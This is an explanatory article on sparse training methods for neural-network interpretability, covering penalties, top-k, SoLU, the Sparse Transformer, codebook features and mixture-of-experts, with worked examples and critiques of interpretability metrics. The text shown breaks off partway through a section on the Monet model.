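# Training neural networks to rely on a sparse set of explanatory internal components

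## What it means to train a network to use few internal parts

Sparse training for interpretability is a group of machine-learning methods that restrict a neural network while it learns, so that the finished network uses few internal parts and people can inspect them. In most interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, researchers instead train a network for performance alone and try to explain it afterwards. The restriction makes the network less accurate or requires more computing power. Researchers need separate tests to determine whether it also produces a correct explanation.

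### Neurons, weights and the residual stream

A neural network performs calculations on lists of numbers, layer by layer. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, often a ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which depends on the input. The weights stay fixed after training. During training, a program combines the network's errors into one number, the loss, and calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, which the program uses to shift each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

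Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, whose individual positions are its channels. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one token at a time. Both read the stream and add their results to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as follows, with $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ and some rescaling steps left out:

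$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the input plus everything earlier layers have added. A researcher can therefore study the contribution of a single part.

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In their survey, Barez and colleagues define the term fairly strictly. The neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must alter the behaviour connected with both. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Superposition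 remains a hypothesis, and the same survey cites a result in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

A circuit is the small set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as matching a closing quotation mark to the opening one. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checking whether the behaviour changes. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the unmodified network computes.

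### Explaining a finished network, or constraining it

The most common tool for explaining a network that has already been trained is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network. It converts the activations at one place in the model into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of them non-zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Researchers train it to rebuild the activations accurately from few non-zero entries, hoping that each entry, called a latent, will stand for a single concept.

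The reconstruction is never exact. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they fed its reconstructions back into the model, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power, so the autoencoder had evidently lost information that mattered. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also object that autoencoders describe activations, while the mechanisms that produce them lie in the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, point out that nobody can tell whether a given latent is a real unit of the model's computation or an artefact of the method, since there is no known correct set of latents to check against.

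The main argument for constraining the network during training is that it avoids the rebuilding step, because the network computes with the sparse parts themselves. The main objection is that this explains only the new, constrained network and leaves existing models opaque. Sharkey and colleagues also judged in 2025 that many attempts to make activations interpretable had performed worse than ordinary networks while still letting superposition "sneak through".

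### What to make sparse

"Sparse" means mostly zero, but the zeros can sit in different places.

Under activation sparsity, only a few neurons are non-zero on any one input, and different inputs use different neurons. Korznikov and colleagues' main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP block, of which at most eight fire per token. Under weight sparsity, most connection weights are exactly zero on every input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, the sparsest of which has about one non-zero weight in a thousand.

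Circuit sparsity means that most concepts in a network do not interact directly with most others. Activation sparsity does not ensure this, because a neuron that fires on one token in a thousand may still connect to every channel of the residual stream, leaving hundreds of connections for a person to trace. Weight sparsity removes most of these connections, which gives circuit sparsity if one accepts that the network's own neurons and channels represent its concepts. However, weight-sparse models take a great deal of compute to train.

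A designer can also switch off neurons or weights in groups. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, attached one on/off gate to all the weights of a neuron, so that the whole neuron is kept or removed. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, are sparse only at the level of groups. Gao and colleagues class them as weight-dense because nearly all their weights are non-zero.

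Concept bottleneck models instead force the prediction through a layer of concepts that people named in advance. Barez and colleagues call this a semantic constraint and sparsity a structural one. Under a structural constraint, the network forms its own units, and people must then work out what they represent. A bottleneck's units are already named, but they cannot cover concepts that people did not list.

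### Penalties and top-k

A common way to get sparsity is to add a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much task performance is traded for a smaller penalty. The natural penalty is L0, the count of non-zero entries. Louizos and colleagues explain that L0 is hard to use because the count changes only when a value reaches zero, not as it shrinks, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Trying every combination is impractical, since $n$ weights have $2^n$ on/off patterns. The standard substitute is L1, the sum of the absolute values, which has a usable slope but also pulls every value towards zero, including the ones worth keeping.

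Six activations are enough to see this: 4.0, 0.3, 1.2, 0, 2.5 and 0.4. Suppose the task is simply to find new values $z_i$ that stay close to the old values $a_i$, with squared error as the task loss and $\lambda = 1$. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i (z_i - a_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

For a positive entry, the slope is $2(z_i - a_i) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z_i = a_i - \lambda/2$. The L1 penalty therefore lowers every entry by $\lambda/2$, here 0.5, stopping at zero. Top-k has no penalty term; it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.

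| | Values | L0 | L1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0, 0.3, 1.2, 0, 2.5, 0.4 | 5 | 8.4 | 0 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 3.5, 0, 0.7, 0, 2.0, 0 | 3 | 6.2 | 1.00 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 4.0, 0, 1.2, 0, 2.5, 0 | 3 | 7.7 | 0.25 |

L1 keeps the same three entries but shrinks the 1.2 by over 40%, and three quarters of the squared error comes from shrinking the entries it keeps. (An L0 penalty with $\lambda = 1$ would give the top-k row here. Dropping an entry lowers the penalty by 1 and raises the squared error by the entry's square, so dropping 0.3 or 0.4 reduces the total, but dropping 1.2 increases it.) In a real network, training can also lower the L1 penalty by making activations smaller and the weights that follow them larger, without changing how many activations are in use. Barez and colleagues note that people who train autoencoders usually fix the length of the outgoing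 weight vectors to prevent this.

Top-k also has faults. It keeps the same number of entries for every input. Given 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.3, the L1 penalty above would set every entry to zero, while top-k with $k = 3$ would keep 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 even if they were noise. Also, a unit that is never among the top $k$ receives no gradient, so it may never recover, and is called "dead". In the autoencoder experiments of Gao and colleagues, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% of latents in the largest autoencoder were dead.

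### Getting a gradient through an on/off switch

Several methods require the network to learn switches that include or exclude individual neurons. Suppose a switch is on when a learned score is above zero, and the score is currently −0.1. Raising it to −0.09 doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero and training doesn't change the score, even if turning the switch on would help a great deal.

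The straight-through estimator gets round this by ignoring the jump when the program works out how to adjust the score. The switch is still fully on or fully off when the network computes its output, but the program calculates the adjustment as though the switch had passed the score along unchanged. If more output from the switch would have lowered the loss, the score rises, and after some steps it crosses zero and the switch turns on.

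Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit this estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They acknowledge that its gradient is biased, meaning wrong on average. The gradient has the right sign with a single layer of switches, but even that is not guaranteed with more layers. People use the estimator because it tends to work. Gao and colleagues use a similar estimator, which replaces the jump with a smooth curve in the backward pass, to learn which parts of a trained model they can prune, or delete, without harming a given behaviour. Louizos and colleagues avoided the original estimator because of its bias. They made the gates random during training and penalised the probability that each gate is open, which varies smoothly.

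### Measuring what the constraint costs

The simplest comparison is between the loss of a sparse network and that of a dense network of equal size, trained without the constraint. "Equal size" is ambiguous, because a sparse network can be very wide and still have few non-zero weights or few active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues compared their main model with two dense models, one with the same width and one with the same loss. The dense model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per MLP block, so the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to predict equally well.

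A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it into the extra computing power needed to reach the same loss under the constraint. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both for training and for use. The choice of measure can completely change how good a result looks. The GPT-4 autoencoder that reduced the model's performance to the level expected from 10% of its training compute scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares using the reconstruction with erasing the activations. Erasing them damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) fits curves of loss against compute for models with a built-in concept module, to test whether the penalty grows or shrinks with scale.

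For classifiers, people mostly report task accuracy. It is easy to understand, but it can stay level while much changes inside the network.

### Why a sparse network may still be hard to understand

Sparsity should make a network's activations easier to read. Suppose two concepts rarely occur together. A network could give each its own neuron, so that the activations are (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for the other. It could equally well rotate the pair by 45 degrees and use (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7), which carry the same information but involve both neurons for each concept. Without a constraint, nothing favours the more readable first version. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), sparsity rules out most such rotations because they turn zeros into non-zeros, but too much sparsity throws information away.

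Early evidence on whether pruning makes networks more interpretable was discouraging. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, an image classifier, and retrained it. They then counted the units whose active regions overlapped with labelled objects, textures or colours in test images. With 16.8% of the weights left, accuracy and the number of interpretable units were the same as before pruning. Both declined with further pruning. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports a worse result, in which heavy pruning of image networks merged dissimilar visual patterns into one concept while accuracy held up.

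These results are evidence against the idea that removing connections is enough. They are weaker evidence against the newer methods, which make connections far sparser and usually also widen the network. Pruning ResNet-50 left it with the same number of neurons, so if superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, pruning would not have reduced it.

Pushing for more sparsity, however, can make the latents less explanatory. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide autoencoder that uses exactly one latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation pattern its own latent, but it would explain nothing because it would only list the possible patterns. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. Sharkey and colleagues mention feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept does not activate on some relevant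 inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. This makes the code sparser, but the general latent no longer means what its label suggests.

So researchers have to test readability separately, and those tests also have weaknesses. In one common test, automated interpretability scoring, a language model writes a description of what activates a unit, and the score measures how well a model can predict the unit's activity from that description. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" received a high score, although the unit did not activate on most uses of the word.

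## Limiting how many neurons fire: softmax linear units and the Sparse Transformer

One way to get activation sparsity is to change the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) introduced the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, a function that makes strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. The Sparse Transformer (October 2026) instead sets a hard limit, using a top-k step to keep at most a fixed number of neurons active in each MLP block.

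### Suppressing the weaker neurons

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, and the largest numbers take much more than a proportional share. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its share:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If four neurons have inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the softmax gives each 4 a share of 0.476 and each 1 a share of 0.024, since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^1$ about 2.7. Multiplying each input by its share gives outputs of roughly (1.9, 0.024, 1.9, 0.024). The ratio of the large values to the small ones rises from 4 in the inputs to about 80 in the outputs.

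SoLU leaves an input concentrated on one neuron almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). It shrinks an evenly spread input, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), to a quarter of its size. Superposition relies on spreading concepts over many neurons, so training with SoLU should favour giving each important concept its own neuron.

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues eliminated this drop by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a list of activations to a standard size, after SoLU. They trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Each had the same loss as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

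To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, three of the researchers rated 600 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They used five model sizes, taking 60 neurons from the SoLU version of each and 60 from the ordinary version. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes reading about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 33% (20 neurons) without SoLU and 42% (25 neurons) with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise, but the researchers do not know whether this explains the result.

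### What the normalisation may have let back in

LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. If every activation is ten times smaller, the result is the same. This undoes part of what SoLU does, as two patterns over four neurons show (leaving out LayerNorm's learned adjustments, and measuring size as the square root of the sum of squares):

| Input | After SoLU | Size after SoLU | After LayerNorm | Size after LayerNorm |
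|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | 0.52 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |

SoLU leaves the shared pattern about seven times weaker than the concentrated one, but LayerNorm then rescales them to equal strength. The rest of the network therefore receives the shared pattern at full strength, while researchers who inspect activations before LayerNorm, as Elhage and colleagues did, see it only faintly.

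They also point out that the denominator of the softmax cancels completely:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

The denominator is the part of SoLU that makes neurons compete with one another. When LayerNorm is added, the denominator changes the activations people read but not what the network computes.

One of the researchers looked for hidden patterns in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples and found that, after LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. He did not sort them blind, so this is suggestive at best. Performance recovered once features could overlap again, which is circumstantial evidence for superposition, but LayerNorm may also have helped training in other ways. LayerNorm also seems to have made neurons more readable by itself, since a 16-layer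 model with LayerNorm and no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

The team later lost confidence in the ratings too. They explain in a note added after publication that a neuron's strongest activations are weak evidence of whether it has a single meaning overall, especially once people design models to have clean strong activations.

### Why one active neuron may still have several meanings

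Setting weak activations to exactly zero would leave LayerNorm nothing to enlarge. Anthropic's researchers tried this but gave up on it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that they even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, which needs several neurons to be active together, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

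They explain this with a very small model. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training lowers the loss, so it produces the polysemantic neuron, which fires for both.

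Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's architecture could not make its neurons fully monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one concept. I think their example does not rule out that possibility.

With three such neurons, the model could assign one each to A, B and C and predict D's token when none fires, bringing the loss to zero. The pressure to share neurons comes from having too few of them, so a wider layer should reduce it. Some pressure may remain, because language may contain more useful features than any practical layer has neurons.

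### A hard limit and a very wide layer

Korznikov and colleagues combined a hard limit with a lot of extra width. Each MLP block in their Sparse Transformer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

$V_{\text{in}}$ holds the neurons' incoming weights. Each neuron still active after the top-k step adds its column of $V_{\text{out}}$, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. With $K = 8$, the block's output is a weighted sum of at most eight known vectors.

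The models have five layers and a residual stream of 256 channels, and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The 35 models combine seven widths, from 1 to 64 times the 256 channels (the multiplier is $M$), with five settings for $K$: 8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit. The seven models with no limit are dense.

To limit the number of dead neurons, the training program gave new random weights every 1,000 steps to neurons that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million. This procedure, called resampling, comes from work on sparse autoencoders. It worked less well in the widest models. With $M = 64$ and $K = 8$, 22.9% of neurons were dead at the end of training. The main model has $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, the sparsest setting with few dead neurons (3.5%). Each of its blocks has 8,192 neurons, which fire on about one token in a thousand on average.

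### What a smaller k costs

From the 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss on text held back from training:

$$\mathcal{L}(M, K) = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

At $M = 32$, it gives

$$K = 64: \quad 1.696 \times 0.8766 \times 0.9395 \approx 1.397$$

$$K = 8: \quad 1.696 \times 0.8766 \times 0.9693 \approx 1.441$$

Going from 64 active neurons to eight thus raises the predicted loss by 0.044, or about 3%. But the main model's measured loss was 1.466, 0.025 above the prediction, so the formula's error for this model is more than half the predicted increase. All 35 models also share one random seed, so the experiment does not measure how much the loss would vary if the same model were trained with different seeds.

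Extra width can compensate for a smaller $K$. According to the formula, compensating for a cut in $K$ from 64 to 8 takes $8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$ times as many neurons (1.9 to 3.0 times at the extremes of the confidence intervals). A model with $M = 32$ would need an $M$ of about 73, which is wider than any model in the experiment and beyond the width at which almost a quarter of neurons died. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because it lets the loss fall towards zero as the layer widens, and no model can predict text perfectly.

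Much of the Sparse Transformer's extra computation comes from the width of its MLP. The dense model with the same loss has $M = 4$, so its MLP is one eighth as wide. Across five layers, the Sparse Transformer's MLP blocks contain about 21 million weights and the dense model's contain 2.6 million. A small $K$ can save only part of the extra computation, because the network has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest. Even if a program then skipped the zeros, the sparse block would need about four times as many multiplications as the dense one. Mixture-of-experts models avoid calculating every activation by choosing a group of neurons first.

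TinyStories uses simple language, and results on ordinary web text are less encouraging. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied top-k to the residual stream, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, in all but the last two layers. In their largest model, which had 24 layers, 64 of 2,048 numbers stayed active. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 9.33 to 11.63, so the loss rose by 0.22. A dense model with eight layers did better, at 11.22. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above guessing, though Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences in accuracy as "just a few points". They limited the residual stream and did not widen the model 32-fold, so these figures do not apply directly to the Sparse Transformer. They do show that a small loss penalty on children's stories is weak evidence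 about larger models.

### Using the sparse model to test other methods

Korznikov and colleagues also used the eightfold difference in width to test superposition. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks with 8,192. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. For example, one dense neuron combined sparse neurons that fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon". The superposition hypothesis predicts this overlap, although here it came from deliberate compression rather than from learning to predict text.

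The sparse block also provides a test for sparse autoencoders, because its output is a sum of a few fixed, known vectors. An autoencoder recovered these vectors poorly even with the correct number of latents and the correct $K$. The closest latent to each true vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.709. This supports building sparsity into the model, because the autoencoder missed many of the model's own units even under favorable conditions.

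### How readable the neurons are

Korznikov and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, described each neuron from the texts that activated it most. Using only that description, it then predicted which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of them did, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP block | Score | 95% interval |
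|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192, at most 8 active | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The dense model of the same width scores only 0.667, so width alone accounts for little of the improvement. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept in each, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the lesson at the end of a story.

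Weak activations are less consistent. One neuron fires on the colon or dash that comes before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". It also fires, at about a tenth of its peak, on "that" in "she heard that" and on "It" in "It was foolish". The automated test would rarely catch this, because it picks active texts in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron. Elhage and colleagues' ratings had much the same limitation.

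### What automated scores can miss

A more basic worry is that untrained networks can also score well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual numbers, so the test does detect some structure. But latents from random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, a pattern that is easy to describe and predict. Latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, but the score does not measure that range. The gap between trained and random networks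 was clearer in the smallest models, which is mildly reassuring for a model as small as the Sparse Transformer.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with an almost identical test. Autoencoders whose latents had to keep their output directions close to random starting points scored 0.88, against 0.90 for unrestricted ones. Scores fell further when the input weights, which largely determine what activates a latent, were fixed at random values. Only about 30% of latents then scored above 0.7. Purely random detectors therefore probably could not reach the Sparse Transformer's average of 0.866, but that is an inference from a different kind of model.

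People can also be fooled. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which annotators looked for patterns in the texts that most activated a given direction in a model.

According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, they found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of sets of random sentences.

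Scores also depend on how researchers design the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the scoring procedure affect scores more than the type of autoencoder does. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined a common version of the test, in which a language model judges whether marked words fit a description. A rule that used only the number of marks, given how many the inactive examples carried, was right 96.9% of the time. Language models that read the description were right 83.8% of the time. The Sparse Transformer's test concerns whole texts, so this shortcut probably does not apply to it. Chen concludes that the level of a score provides little information about the explanation, but does not show that published rankings are wrong.

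By that reasoning, the gap between 0.866 and 0.605 is better evidence than the 0.866 itself, because all the models were scored on the same test. Even the gap may partly reflect how rarely the sparse neurons fire. A random inactive text will seldom resemble the trigger of a neuron that fires on one token in a thousand, so a vague description can be enough to tell active texts from inactive ones. Inactive texts that nearly match the description would make a harder test. The comparison also lacks an untrained Sparse Transformer. Top-k would make its neurons fire rarely even with random weights, so its score would show how much of the 0.866 comes from training.

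### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

Circuits provide evidence that does not depend on a language model's descriptions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the Sparse Transformer predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by how much each affected this probability and added them to a circuit step by step, measuring two ratios:

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

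$P_{\text{full}}$ is the intact model's probability for "eat". $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with only the circuit's neurons set to zero. A perfect circuit has $F = 1$ and $C = 0$.

Eleven neurons were enough for $F = 0.95$ and $C = 0.2$. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others to a hungry character or a name, and those in later layers raise the probability of "eat". Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely, which is good evidence that the neuron is labeled correctly.

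Their check with random neurons is less informative. Setting eleven random neurons to zero left the probability almost unchanged, but at most about 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons can fire on a prompt of ten tokens. If the random neurons came from the whole model, most draws would have contained no active neurons.

Across 16 prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to reach $F = 0.95$. The range was 3 to 49, excluding one prompt that did not reach this threshold with 50. The model could sometimes produce the answer without the small circuit. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left about 90% of the original probability. Studying only those three neurons would reveal one way the model can predict "mirror" and miss the others.

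The model was also at least 80% confident on all 16 prompts, so they are weak evidence of how it handles uncertain predictions. The circuits contain only MLP neurons. The attention parts, which carry information about "hungry" to the end of the sentence, have no sparsity limit and keep running while the researchers switch neurons off. An eleven-neuron circuit therefore leaves out part of the computation that produces "eat".

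## Choosing a few clusters for each input: codebook features and sparse experts

A top-k gate chooses among single neurons. A network can also sort its inputs into clusters and give each cluster a fixed vector, as in codebook features, or its own small network (an expert), as in a mixture-of-experts layer.

### Replacing a vector with entries from a codebook

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, took transformers that had already learned their task, inserted codebooks and trained them further. A codebook is a learned list of vectors, or codes, typically 10,000 of them. When a layer produces a vector $a$, the codebook measures how closely its direction matches each code $c_i$, using cosine similarity. It then replaces $a$ with the sum of the $k$ best matches, the set $S$:

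$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}, \qquad a \;\to\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Each attention head or MLP block can have its own codebook, which acts on the vector before it enters the residual stream.

Suppose $k = 1$ and the codes are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). The vector (3, 1) has similarities of 0.95, 0.32 and −0.89 with them, so the codebook replaces it with (2, 0). It also replaces (4, 2) with (2, 0), so later layers cannot distinguish (3, 1) from (4, 2).

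Tamkin and colleagues add a term to the loss that moves each code toward the centre of its cluster. The term is the squared distance between each vector and its replacement, and it adjusts only the codes, not the layers that produce the vectors. If (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2) all choose the code (2, 0), their squared distances from it are 0, 2 and 8, a total of 10. Moving the code to their average, (3, 1), reduces the total to 4, the lowest possible. K-means, a standard clustering method, moves its centres in the same way. The prediction loss also affects the codes, so they end up near the averages rather than exactly on them.

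With a larger $k$, only the sum of the chosen codes has to be close to the vector, so each code is more like a component shared by many vectors than a cluster centre. With $k = 2$, the codebook in the example replaces both (3, 1) and (1, 3) with (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2). A top-k gate on neurons would have kept the two vectors distinct, because it preserves the size of each selected activation.

Dropping the sizes helps because each code is then either on or off, so the network can't pass on information through weak activations, as SoLU models may do. But the codes carry little information. Eight codes chosen from 10,000 carry at most 91 bits, while 1,024 numbers stored at a coarse four bits each can carry 4,096 bits.

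### What the codebooks cost

Tamkin and colleagues first used an artificial task in which they knew all the concepts. A program moves at random through 100 numbered states, each of which leads to ten others, and outputs the two digits of every state it visits. A four-layer transformer learns to continue the sequence. The table gives the share of the transformer's generated steps that are permitted moves between states (codebook sizes also vary between rows).

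| Where the codebooks are | Codes per codebook, k | Allowed steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention only | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 95.8% |

They chose the third model for close study. It is the simplest to read, because each codebook passes on a single code, but more than a third of its steps break the rules.

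Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to a 24-layer language model with 410 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. Codebooks with $k = 8$ on the attention heads lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%. They call the loss of performance "modest", but an ordinary model with 160 million parameters reached 46.8%, so the codebooks lowered accuracy about as much as shrinking the model by 60%. On the MLP blocks, 100 codes gave only 42.5%. Accuracy rose to 48.5% when they cut each block's output into 16 pieces and allowed 64 codes per piece, but the 1,024 active codes then matched the 1,024 numbers in the output, so the representation was hardly sparse. Codebooks also halved the speed of text generation in a model of this size, even with a fast search method.

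Training only the codebooks of a frozen 24-layer model gave 31% accuracy, so about a third of the performance depended on the network adapting to the codebooks. This result supports constraining the network during training, but it also means that the codes describe the adapted network rather than the original.

### Switching codes on

In the artificial task, many codes each responded to one state. When such a code was on, the state was present 97.1% of the time on average. For the best single neuron, set to catch the same share of cases, the figure was 70.5%.

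Tamkin and colleagues then swapped these codes for the codes of other states. Across 500 random swaps, changing the codes in all the MLP layers shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to ones that fit the new state. Changing the codes in only one MLP layer had much less effect, so several layers evidently store the state.

In the language models, they looked for codes that stayed on for more than half of a text, hand-picked those that seemed to follow a topic, and forced them on as the model generated text. The Wikipedia model normally mentioned football in 7.5% of its texts. Forcing on one football code in each codebook that had one raised this to 47.5%, and replacing all eight active codes in those codebooks raised it to 95%. For songs, the figures were 20%, 32.5% and 85%.

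These tests show that the codes cause the topic to appear. They provide little evidence about the quality of the writing, because the researchers only searched for words such as "goal" and "league". For example, a children's-story model steered towards slides wrote about a big cake that wanted to escape and explore the world. The tests also don't rule out that a football code has other effects.

### Routing tokens to experts

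A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP block with several smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router. The router multiplies the residual stream by learned weights to get a score for each expert, keeps the highest few scores and turns them into shares $g_i$ with a softmax. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_i g_i\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is zero for every expert not chosen.

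A router that picks a single expert divides up the possible inputs much as a codebook does. Each expert handles vectors that point in a certain range of directions, whatever their length. But an expert's output can vary with its input, while a code adds the same vector every time it is chosen. Knowing which expert was active therefore reveals less about what the layer did than knowing which code was.

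In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) point out that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP whose neurons switch off in blocks. For example, eight experts with 2,048 neurons each make a layer of 16,384 neurons, of which 4,096 are available if the router picks two experts. But the neurons inside a chosen expert can still all be active at once.

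### Monet: a quarter of a million experts from shared halves

When a layer has only a few experts, each must handle many unrelated subjects. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) therefore built language models with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many experts separately would take a great deal of memory. They calculated that a million experts with only one neuron each would need 4.3 billion weights per layer in a model with 2,048 channels.

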